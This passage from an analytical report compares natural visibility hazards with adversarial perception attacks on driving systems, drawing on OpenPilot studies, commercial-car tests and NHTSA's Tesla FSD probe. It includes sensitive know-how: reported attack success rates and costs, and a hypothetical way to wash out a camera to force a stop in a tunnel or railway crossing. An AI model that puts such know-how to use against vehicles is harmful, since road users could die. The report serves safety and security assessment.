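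These gains are large enough to justify the training, but the search may not have caused them, because neither study trained a classifier on equally realistic damage or drops generated without the search. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues made that comparison for weather and found that searching for the worst settings helped in rain but not in snow.

For shadows, the objection still stands when it comes to ordinary safety. The search by Zhong and colleagues needed an average of only 91 tries to find a shadow that fooled the American sign classifier, which suggests that such shadows are not extremely rare among those the search could produce. This doesn't show how common they are on real roads, where buildings, trees and the height of the sun limit which shadows can occur. A researcher could find out by simulating the shadows at a few thousand real junctions through the year and counting the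 errors. The objection matters little for security, since an attacker only has to produce the shadow once.

### One event on two lists

Sunlight that forms false lane markings on a road should be on both the safety team's list of triggering conditions and the security team's list of threat scenarios. A homeowner who puts up a slatted canopy for shade might unknowingly cause the same error as an attacker. The equipment in the real-car test cost less than $250 and needed no contact with the car or the road surface, so a security team could hardly dismiss the attack as infeasible. If only the safety team listed the event, it might rate the exposure as very low and stop there, while nobody would look for canopies that already cast such stripes if only the security team listed it.

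The safety and security teams can share a test but need different results from it. The safety team can measure an error rate by randomly varying the sun's position and the shadow's shape and darkness, provided the random values reflect conditions on real roads. The security team can search the same settings to find out how many tries an attacker would need. The LanEvil++ scenes are editable, so researchers could add such a search to them.

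Training a classifier on signs with random shadows, as a safety team might do anyway, also seems to help it resist deliberate ones, though most attacks still succeed. When Zhong and colleagues retrained their classifiers this way, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 59% on American signs and from 90% to 74% on German ones, while accuracy on clean signs fell by less than 0.1 points. The average number of tries the attack needed rose from 91 to 850 for the American signs.

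### Why filters for unnatural patterns fail

Some defences look for the strange textures of adversarial patches or try to remove them, but an attack that looks like rain has few such textures. Liu and colleagues measured the statistical distance between their generated raindrop images and real ones. It was only 1.023 times the distance between two random halves of the real images. A filter strict enough to reject the generated drops would probably reject a lot of real rain too.

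People do not reliably notice these attacks either. In a study with simulated driving videos, 83.6% of participants failed to spot the bright stripes on the road, so a Level 2 driver may well fail to intervene. The optimized shadows with low realism scores may be an exception, since their simple shapes could make them easier to notice.

Software that cleans images before classification helps only partly. The best cleaning method that Irshad and colleagues tried raised accuracy on attacked German signs from 0.33% to 48.54%, but lowered accuracy on clean signs from 99.68% to 86.41%. Blurring, compression and similar filters gave limited protection against the bright stripes. Tracking lanes over time did better and stopped 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lanes. Tracking checks whether a lane moves as a lane should and doesn't depend on the pattern looking artificial, so it is a sensible check for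 stripes from either an attacker or a garden fence.

If a sign is too damaged or shaded to read with confidence, the car can respond safely by slowing down and checking a map, without determining whether the damage or shade is accidental or deliberate.

### Telling accident from intent afterwards

Crash investigators need to know whether the cause was natural or deliberate, because a road authority or carmaker may have to answer for the first, while the second is a matter for the police. Attacks that imitate nature make this hard to determine. Etim calls the attacker's advantage "plausible deniability", since a leaf stuck to a sign could have come from a nearby tree. A sticker at least shows that a person put it there, but raindrops dry and a shadow may have moved off the sign before anyone arrives, so the car's own recordings could be the only evidence.

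Even a good recording may not show whether a misread sign was attacked or damaged by accident. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 damaged signs has been altered to fool cars, and that the table's error rates for damaged signs apply. Out of 100,000 damaged signs, 100 are attacks, and cars misread 91 of them. Cars also misread about 9,890 of the other 99,900. A misread sign therefore has only a 0.9% chance of being an attack. That is about nine times the chance before the misreading, but accidental damage is still far more likely.

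Investigators could improve these odds by running the recorded image through other classifiers. In the dataset where damage found by search fooled its intended classifier 91% of the time, it fooled other classifiers about 49% of the time on average. An error that only the car's own software makes is therefore slightly suspicious, though natural damage can fool one classifier and not another. The same error at several junctions on the same day, or a witness who saw somebody at the sign, would be stronger evidence of tampering.

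## Whether perception errors become dangerous driving

A misread sign causes harm only if it changes how the car drives. Tests of whole driving systems show that detector errors predict danger poorly. Some attacks hide a stop sign from the detector in many images without making the car run the sign. A small patch that barely lowers a detector's precision can leave the planning software without a path. Few of these tests also run the same driving software in fog or rain, so there is little direct evidence on how attacks and weather compare in their effects on driving.

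### Why one wrong image may change nothing

Tracking software accepts an object only after several detections and drops it only after several misses in a row. Baidu's driving software, Apollo, requires four detections and six misses, while one research tracker requires 40 misses. At 20 images a second, six misses last 0.3 seconds and 40 last two seconds. If the detector misses a tracked sign in a share *q* of images, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the next *R* images is *q*^*R*. For an attack that hides the sign in 60% of images, that chance is 4.7% for six images and practically zero for 40. For an attack that hides it in 98% of images, the chances are 89% and 45%.

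Other parts of the car can also correct an error. Radar measures the distance to the car in front without using the camera's picture, a stored map may contain the stop sign, and a planner that keeps a long gap leaves room for a late reaction. Braking distance limits how late a correction can come. A car at 30 mph that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 15 metres to stop, so if it first detects the stop sign at 10 metres, the detection is correct but too late. If the car is already braking for the sign, losing sight of it at 10 metres should matter little.

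In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how much these protections help. They filmed printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres, measured how often each detector found them at each distance, and then removed detections at the same rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller like OpenPilot's. They tried five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. In the settings where the car stopped correctly for a sign without an attack, none of the attacks made it cross the stop line.

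One of these attacks had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but this is misleading because the detector also missed the plain sign in 66.4% of images, averaged in the same way. The attack therefore added less than five percentage points. The detector was an old one that could not find any stop sign beyond 20 metres, and between 10 and 20 metres it found the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one.

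The result also depends on how hard the car can brake. With braking at 6 m/s², one of the attacks never made the car overrun the stop line. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 m/s², which makes the braking distance about three quarters longer, the same attack succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with a tracker that drops an object after five missed detections. They then redesigned the attacks to take tracking and braking into account, and the rate of stop sign violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The earlier attacks had therefore failed partly because they were not designed to affect the whole car. The researchers filmed only on sunny days and set the simulation at noon in sunshine.

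### Precision and safety can diverge

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) had already found a gap between detection accuracy and driving safety in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*. They attacked two detectors that use paired cameras, Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, on 600 recorded street and highway scenes. A planner then used the detected objects to find a path to a point 15 metres ahead, in the same lane or the next one. The safe driving rate is the share of scenes in which the planner found a path that did not hit a real object.

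The table gives results for staying in lane, with average precision for the easiest class of objects.

| Detector and attack | Average precision | Safe driving rate |
|---|---|---|
| DSGN, tiny change to every pixel | 70.9% → 22.0% | 95.8% → 96.0% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch anywhere in the image | 56.5% → 53.2% | 95.3% → 80.1% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch in the part of the image the car is heading for | 56.5% → 47.8% | 95.3% → 54.7% |

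Both kinds of attack made the detectors report objects that did not exist. Changing every pixel produced many false objects, but almost all were beside the road, outside the car's path. The patch produced only a few, but these could block the lane. Zhang and colleagues suspected that plain asphalt is harder to turn into a false object than trees and buildings. When they replaced the roadside with road texture in example scenes, the false objects there disappeared.

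Most of the fall from 95.3% to 54.7% came from scenes in which the planner found no path. Their share rose from 3.6% to 42.5%, while the share with a collision rose only from about 1.1% to 2.7%. The study did not test anything beyond the planner, so it does not show what a car would do without a path. A real car would probably brake, which could be safe on an empty street and dangerous on a motorway.

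Zhang and colleagues call precision and safety "decoupled", which is too strong. Under the most severe whole-image attack, Stereo R-CNN's collision rate for moving into the right lane rose from 3.3% to 11.3%. Their precision measure also rejects any detection whose box overlaps the real object by 70% or less, although a planner could still steer around a slightly misplaced box. With perfect detections, the planner drove safely in 98.0% of scenes, but they did not test it with no detections at all. If it still drove safely in, say, 90% of scenes, most of the scenes would be too easy to reveal a bad detector. They also did not test weather, and each plan came from a single moment, so the car had no chance to correct itself.

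### OpenPilot and its safeguards

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a closed-loop test of OpenPilot in six simulated highway situations. OpenPilot is a Level 2 system that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead. They changed the output of its neural network directly, instead of showing patches to the camera, so that the car ahead seemed 10 to 38 metres further away or the road seemed to curve differently. They took the size of these changes from earlier attack studies.

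Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident. The table shows the percentage of accidents that different safeguards prevented. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react, and the command check blocked acceleration and braking outside set limits.

| Safeguard | Wrong distance | Wrong curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| Emergency braking that uses the false data | 19.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 |
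| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Driver and command check | 45.0 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| Driver, command check and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100 | 53.3 | 51.7 |

When only the distance was wrong, a separate sensor raised the share of accidents prevented from a fifth to all of them. It helped much less against false curvature, because braking does not return a car to its lane.

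With both errors present, the driver alone did better than the driver with all the safeguards. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver. But adding only the command check had already reduced performance from 69.2% to 38.3%, and adding emergency braking then improved it. The command check, or its interaction with the driver, seems a more likely cause. Testing each safeguard separately would not have revealed this conflict.

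OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, ten of them when the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. Subtracting these accidents from those in the attacked runs still leaves a large effect, but the software failed in half of the sudden-braking runs even without an attack.

Chen and colleagues varied the weather only by changing the tyres' grip. With 75% less friction, as on ice, the safeguards prevented 18.3% of the accidents from false curvature, compared with 47.3% on a dry road. For false distance, the rate fell only from 50.8% to 43.3%. The paper does not report runs on ice without an attack, so it is unclear how many of these accidents the ice alone caused. Changing the light in the simulator disrupted OpenPilot's normal operation, so the researchers could not test it, and the bad weather in their tests did not affect the camera.

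*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion study from the same university, compares random noise with attacks on OpenPilot's network, but it uses recorded video, so no car responds to the errors. When the vehicle ahead was less than 20 metres away, random noise changed the network's distance estimate by an average of 0.3 metres and the strongest attack by 34.5 metres. Noise did more harm than the same type of attack to a separate stop sign detector, which found 63% of signs under noise and 89% under attack.

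The defences could create new dangers. Randomly resizing and padding the images cut the error under the strongest attack from 34.5 to 5.0 metres at close range, but it made vehicles 60 to 80 metres away seem 21 to 24 metres closer, which could cause needless braking. Another defence, which repairs the image with a generative model, took one to two seconds per image. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres.

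### Altered signs and commercial cars

Tests on commercial cars have given conflicting results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from leading brands. Their 30 set-ups combined three published attacks, two networks for computing the attack patterns, and stop and speed limit signs. The attack failed in all three attempts in 28 set-ups and succeeded in all three in the other two, in both cases by hiding a stop sign from the same car.

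The researchers noticed that some cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach. To create a false one, it has to work only once. If *f*ⱼ is the chance of success in the *j*-th interval long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the intervals are independent, then

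P(sign stays hidden) = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five intervals, a hiding attack succeeds in all five 3.1% of the time, and a false sign appears in at least one 96.9% of the time.

Memory has similar effects on natural errors. It helps when passing spray hides a sign now and then, but not when thick fog hides the sign until the car is too close to stop. It also makes brief mistakes last longer. If an advertisement has a 1% chance of being misread as a speed limit sign in each of five independent intervals, the car has a 4.9% chance of storing a false limit.

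The results suggest that memory is not the main reason the attacks failed, although Wang and colleagues consider it a major one. In their tests, the car without a memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, while the car that the attacks fooled had a memory. A simpler explanation is that patterns computed against public networks often don't work on a manufacturer's own network.

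The tests also favoured the cars because they took place at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, with none in rain, fog or darkness. At that speed, a car had about six times as long to recognise each sign as it would at 30 mph on a normal street. The researchers judged success by the sign shown on the dashboard, which does not prove that a car would have braked for it.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

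None of these driving tests added fog or rain to what the camera saw. LanEvil++ tested complete driving systems on natural illusions, but without attacks, and the driving scores in *Safety2Drive* come from its standard scenarios. However, *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (Roberts, 2025) presents a method for testing the safety and cybersecurity of driving software together.

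A fair comparison would use the same car, software version, route, traffic, starting speed, brakes and driver reaction time for each cause of perception error. It would also include runs with neither fog nor an attack, with each alone, and with both, as in the tests of patches in bad weather. Separate runs should test how rain affects visibility and how it affects tyre grip, because otherwise a longer skid could be mistaken for a perception failure.

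Because trackers bridge short gaps in detection but not long ones, the comparison should also preserve the order of the missed images. The simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues removed detections at random, so it could not reproduce the long runs of misses caused by a lasting shadow or fog bank. Replaying the recorded sequence of detections would be better.

Speed is harder to hold constant because a well-designed car slows down in fog. Testers could run each case twice, once at a fixed speed to isolate the effect of the perception error and once with the car setting its own speed. If fog is as dangerous as the patch in the first test but much less dangerous in the second, the difference comes from the car detecting the fog and slowing down. In both tests, they should record where the car stops, how close it comes to a collision and whether it brakes unnecessarily.

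### Failures that appear only in the moving car

Some perception failures, such as a sign missed in one image or a false object on the pavement, usually have no effect on the car's path. Other failures appear only in the vehicle's behaviour, so a test of the detector alone does not reveal them. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 papers on attacks that changed a vehicle's behaviour. The outcomes include collisions, lane departures, ignored signs, sudden braking and complete stops. In one of the papers, false laser echoes made a car brake suddenly or freeze.

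The review cannot show how often perception errors lead to dangerous driving, because it excluded papers that reported no such outcome. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found a lack of research on why some attacks do not affect the vehicle, and note that studies of failures in bad weather do not test attacks.

A correction can cause new failures. Chen, Xiao and colleagues also tried a learned controller that took over when OpenPilot's commands looked wrong. When the distance was false, the controller cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.8% of runs. A test that counted only forward collisions would have missed these failures.

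Overestimating the distance to the car ahead can delay the handover to the driver. Collision warnings often use the time to collision, which is this distance divided by the closing speed. At a closing speed of 20 mph, a 10-metre overestimate adds 1.1 seconds to the calculated time, so the warning comes 1.1 seconds late. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react then has 1.1 seconds less to brake. The calculation is the same whether haze or an adversarial patch caused the overestimate.

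The cause of a perception error may still affect whether a Level 3 car asks the driver to take over. Fog tends to lower detection scores across the whole image, which software can monitor. A patch on one vehicle can leave the rest of the image normal, so the car may not alert the driver. Engineers who tested handovers only in fog could conclude that the alert works well and not discover that a patch might fail to trigger it.

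### A safe stop in the wrong place

A Level 4 car must stop safely when conditions fall outside its operational design domain. Suppose a car may drive only when it can see at least 60 metres, and that it estimates visibility from the contrast in its camera image. If fog reduces the estimate to 50 metres, the car pulls over or stops in its lane, as its designers intended.

On a clear day, an attacker could wash out the camera's picture with strong light. The software would measure low contrast, estimate visibility at 50 metres and stop the car, as it would in fog. This could happen even if the detector made no mistakes, because the attacker only has to trigger a safety function that already works.

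A stop caused by an attack on a clear day can be more dangerous than one caused by fog, because other drivers may be travelling at full speed and not expect a stationary car. In fog, they can see the reason to slow down, and many will already have done so. An attacker could also cause the stop in a tunnel, on a railway crossing or at a busy junction. The safety team might record the stop as a success, and the security team might overlook it if they look only for attacks that make the car miss an object. A joint assessment would list "stops in an unsafe place" as a failure mode, with fog and attacks as its two causes.

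This example is based on a plausible design, and none of the driving tests above tried to trigger such a stop. The closest evidence is that a patch left Zhang and colleagues' planner without a path in 42.5% of scenes.

Lowering the visibility limit would make it harder for an attacker to stop the car, but the car would then keep driving in thicker fog. Waiting two seconds to confirm the reading would filter out a brief flash, but at 50 km/h the car would travel another 28 metres with a camera that might really be blind. Comparing the camera with LiDAR is more promising, because fog weakens both, while a light aimed at the camera may affect only the camera. If the LiDAR still has its normal range, the car could continue slowly to a lay-by instead of stopping at the junction. In real fog the car would have fewer options, so engineers should test the route to the stopping place both in fog and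 with a light aimed at the camera.

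## What crash records and attack estimates show about frequency

Driving tests can show that fog or an altered sign makes a car fail, but not how often this happens on public roads. Crash reports partly show how often it happens in natural conditions. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating nine crashes of Teslas in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. There are almost no comparable records of attacks on perception, so researchers estimate their risk from how cheap, easy and inconspicuous the attacks would be.

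### Nine crashes in poor visibility

The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 driver assistance system that relies only on cameras. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) in March 2026. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, as Chakraborty explains in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026). According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one fatal. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

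The suspected defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the driver got no warning or got one only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the driver wasn't warned in time.

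Tesla began to develop an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to alert the driver once something starts to obscure the view. Engineers could compare the answers directly with the stopping distance. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall, and the investigation appeared to still be open.

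The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, "such as airborne obscurants or light sources", and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. The source of the light doesn't matter, so the definition would include a crash that someone caused by shining a lamp at the camera. It would not include a crash caused by an adversarial patch on a clear day, because nothing obscures the camera's view. None of the 24 requests covers whether anyone created the conditions on purpose.

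### Why nine crashes do not give a rate

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is about 2.8 per million, but a failure rate would have to be based on the distance driven with FSD engaged in fog, glare or dust. The crashes happened over several years, and some owners may hardly ever use FSD. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not by weather. The share of FSD driving in fog also depends on whether drivers trust the system there. NHTSA asked Tesla to account for several public statements, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

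The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

A 2021 order requires carmakers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact and either somebody was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counts nearly 4,000 such reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla redacts the crash description in 99.9% of them and the software version in virtually all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. NHTSA can ask Tesla for the details, but outside researchers can't count how many of these crashes happened in fog, let alone look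 for signs of tampering.

Police accounts don't fill the gap. In August 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. The police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, but Lambert found in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) that Tesla's report to the regulator marked the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". This doesn't prove that the software caused the crash, but police officers who don't know that a car was partly driving itself have little reason to ask what its cameras detected. In November, Hill and Parkinson described three more fatal crashes of this kind, and the same problem with redacted records, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026).

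Failures that don't cause a crash are even less likely to be recorded. If FSD misses a stop sign but the driver brakes or no other car is coming, the order does not require a report.

Regulators also judge the opposite failure, needless braking, by its record. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA ended that investigation in July because the demonstrated hazard was low. That judgment may well be right for braking that occurs by chance, but not when an attacker chooses the moment.

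### Deliberate interference on public roads

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This is probably the closest thing to an attack on perception that has happened on public roads. The protesters needed no computed pattern, and the cars responded by stopping, which is normally the safe thing to do. In February 2024, a crowd in the same city set fire to a driverless taxi, but this was vandalism, since the damage didn't depend on what the car detected. Hackers have also broken into connected vehicles, but through their electronics and networks, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers such attacks well.

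There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone using an adversarial patch, a projected image or an altered sign to make an automated car crash on a public road. Researchers have demonstrated many such attacks, but they used simulators, closed areas and, for attacks on four commercial cars, a rooftop car park.

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) cites a finding that more than 86% of reported attacks on autonomous vehicles target perception, and that about 60% of these target cameras. These are attacks that researchers published, which the word "reported" can obscure. The percentages therefore describe what researchers choose to study, and a carmaker should not use them to predict what will happen to its cars.

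The record may be empty because attacks are difficult and therefore rare. Published attack patterns failed in 28 of the 30 set-ups that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on commercial cars. Most cars with automated steering and braking also have a driver who can correct a mistake.

Adversarial attacks may also be rare because few people have a motive to carry them out. Somebody who wants to cause a collision at a junction can remove the stop sign, which endangers human drivers too and requires no knowledge of neural networks. The San Francisco protesters who wanted to stop driverless cars needed only a traffic cone. Motives could change as driverless fleets grow, because a pattern that works on one car would then work on thousands.

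It is also possible that attacks have happened and nobody recognised them, because they looked like vandalism or chance. If investigators recognise an attack with probability *d*, the chance that *n* attacks leave no record at all is

(1 − *d*)^*n*

If *d* is one in ten, 28 attacks would still leave an empty record about 5% of the time. If *d* is one in a hundred, almost 300 attacks would do the same. Thousands of attacks would very probably have produced at least one confirmed case, even with poor detection. The empty record is therefore good evidence that successful attacks are not common, but we can't tell from it whether there have been none or a few dozen.

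NHTSA could improve this evidence with little extra work. Its letter already asks for video and vehicle data from each crash in which FSD was engaged in the last 15 seconds, so investigators could check that material for unusual lights, posters or markings. Finding no tampering in the present nine crashes would be only weak evidence that it is rare, because even if tampering caused a quarter of all such crashes, nine in a row without it would occur 7.5% of the time.

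### Scoring attacks without incident data

Chakraborty and Chen tried to estimate the risk in another way. They surveyed 56 papers on physical attacks from 2017 to 2023 and sorted the attacks into eight types. They define risk as the likelihood that somebody will use a given type of attack in real life, and calculate it from a set of factors *R*₁ to *R*ₙ:

Risk(*A*) = P(*A* | *R*₁) × P(*A* | *R*₂) × … × P(*A* | *R*ₙ)

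They list seven factors: the attacker's knowledge of the system, and the attack's effectiveness, robustness to weather and light, ease of deployment, stealth, cost, and whether researchers have tested it on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle. For a first trial, they scored only ease of deployment, stealth and cost. Each factor gets 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with higher scores for attributes that favour the attacker.

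| Attack | Low cost | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a real object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial patch | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.07 |
| Light projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
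| Sound aimed at the camera | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The ranking is broadly plausible. A laser attack can require about $10,000 of equipment that is hard to carry and easy to see on the street, while anyone can print a life-size photograph of a person. A car that mistakes the photograph for a pedestrian may brake abruptly. An ordinary advertisement could cause the same error by accident, so this attack, which has the highest score, also belongs on the safety team's list. Both teams could test for the problem cheaply by surveying existing posters along a route.

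The scores are not probabilities, despite the notation. If they were, a score of 1 would mean that somebody is certain to use the attack. Chakraborty and Chen justify the multiplication on the grounds that the factors influence the attacker independently. But even if the factors are independent both in general and among the attacks that people actually use, the product still has to be divided by P(*A*)^(*n*−1), where P(*A*) is how likely the attack is before anyone considers the factors. Nobody knows P(*A*), which is the frequency missing from the crash records.

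Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that the values are subjective and plan a user study to replace them. Until then, small changes to the values can shift the scores a lot. If a specially shaped object were cheap enough to get 2/3 for cost instead of 1/3, its score would double to 0.67, the same as a patch's. The cheap and inconspicuous sunlight attack on OpenPilot appeared in 2024, after the period the survey covers. Treating it as light projection, but giving it 1 for both cost and stealth, would raise the light projection score from 0.04 to 0.33.

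The lack of scores for effectiveness and robustness is a more serious gap for a joint assessment. An attack that nearly always fails on real cars can rank near the top because effectiveness isn't counted. The score also can't reflect whether fog makes a patch stronger or useless, since that depends on robustness. Rating a patch low (1/3) on both factors would cut its score from 0.67 to 0.07. The definition of risk also leaves out harm, so a poster that stops a car on an empty street outranks camouflage that hides a lorry. Chakraborty and Chen themselves describe the risks of physical attacks as "still unknown" in their policy brief, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (2024).

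Grosse and Alahi's *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (2024) has a broader scope but doesn't calculate a score. They reviewed over 170 papers, including work on backdoors, privacy breaches and the copying of models, and introduced qualitative measures of exposure and severity. Exposure here refers to potential attacks, whereas in HARA it refers to driving situations. They conclude that security evaluations need to be much more realistic and that research should cover different sensors and kinds of attacker more evenly. They also call for more studies of whole systems and of transferability, which is whether an attack computed for one network works on another.

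Transferability is probably the most useful of these for estimating frequency, because most attackers can't examine the network inside a commercial car. If patterns rarely transfer, only people with unusual access or patience could carry out an attack. Pavlitska and colleagues' 2026 risk ratings also rely on the researchers' judgement, so they don't resolve this.

### An attacker can choose the conditions

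For natural conditions, engineers can calculate risk by adding up a product for each condition *c*:

Risk = Σ (share of driving in *c*) × (chance of failure in *c*) × (harm from a failure in *c*)

In a hypothetical example, fog covers 2% of driving, and a car misses 100 in a million stop signs in fog and one in a million in clear weather. Fog then contributes 0.02 × 100 = 2 misses per million signs and clear weather contributes 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, for a total of 2.98. Halving the failures in fog would prevent slightly more misses than eliminating every failure in clear weather. If each miss is equally harmful, engineers can use this comparison to decide where to work first.

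Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack on a stop sign succeeds 20% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in fog. The same method gives an average success rate of

0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 70% = 21%

Fog is so rare that it hardly affects the average success rate. But an attacker who waits for fog succeeds 70% of the time, more than three times the average. The average understates this attacker's success because it weights fog by its share of ordinary driving rather than by how likely the attacker is to act in fog.

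The attacker's gain depends on how long they can wait. The table assumes each day has an independent 2% chance of fog, and the attacker acts on the first foggy day, or on the last available day if no fog comes.

| Days available | Chance of at least one foggy day | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 21% |
| 7 | 13% | 27% |
| 30 | 45% | 43% |
| 90 | 84% | 62% |
| 365 | Almost 100% | 70% |

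Real fog is seasonal and comes in spells, so the exact figures would differ from place to place. An attacker who has to act tomorrow must accept the average, while one with three months gets most of the benefit of waiting.

The average is also the right figure for somebody who puts a sticker on a sign and leaves it there. If cars passed the sign evenly throughout the year, it would fool 21% of them, mostly on clear days. A risk analysis therefore needs to state which attacker it assumes. For a patient attacker with one target, the calculation becomes

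Risk = (chance of an attempt) × (highest value of success × harm in any condition the attacker can choose)

An attacker can choose the junction, the traffic and the weather. The harm an attack causes under the worst conditions is at least as great as its average harm across all conditions, and the worst conditions need not include fog. A poster that creates a false vehicle seems to work best in sunshine, and the harm may be greatest on a fast, dry road.

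This calculation gives an upper limit on what the attacker can achieve per attempt. Real attackers may not know which conditions suit them, because they can rarely test a pattern on the target's own software. The calculation also leaves out the chance of an attempt, which can't be estimated by refining the second term.

### Should natural hazards come first?

On present evidence, natural hazards should take priority over attacks in a limited budget. The EA26002 investigation alone includes a death, whereas no crash has been confirmed to result from an attack on perception. Glare and fog will also return every year without anyone causing them, and millions of cars will drive through them. Adversarial training, a defence against attacks, made Ford and colleagues' classifier much less accurate in fog, so a carmaker that used it could increase the danger from fog.

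This ranking can be disputed because crash records favour causes investigators know how to recognise. Past frequency is also a poor guide to future attacks. The amount of fog changes little from year to year, but the number of attacks could jump within days if somebody published a pattern that worked on a popular car. Carmakers could respond with a software update, but that wouldn't add a radar. They have to choose a car's sensors years before they know how common attacks will be.

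Engineers can calculate how frequent attacks would have to be to matter, even without knowing how frequent they are. In the invented example, natural causes produce 2.98 misses per million signs. An attack that succeeds 21% of the time would match this if cars met an altered sign on about 14 of every million approaches. In a fleet that makes a million approaches a day, one altered sign passed by 14 cars daily would be enough. At a 70% success rate, the attack would need only about four approaches per million.

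This threshold is low enough that a company running driverless taxis in one city shouldn't dismiss attacks just because none are on record. In a Level 2 car, an attentive driver would prevent many of the resulting crashes, but the nine Tesla crashes show that it is dangerous to rely on a driver who may not know the system is performing poorly.

The ranking matters less for measures that help with both causes. NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Radar can detect a vehicle ahead in fog, and a patch made to fool a camera has no obvious effect on it. A better monitor for degraded cameras would help against natural glare and probably against a deliberately aimed lamp, but would do little against a patch. A carmaker could reasonably pay for the radar and the monitor based on the crash record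 alone, and test both against deliberate interference at little extra cost. It could then fund patch-specific defences only where the threshold calculation justifies them and they don't reduce performance in fog.
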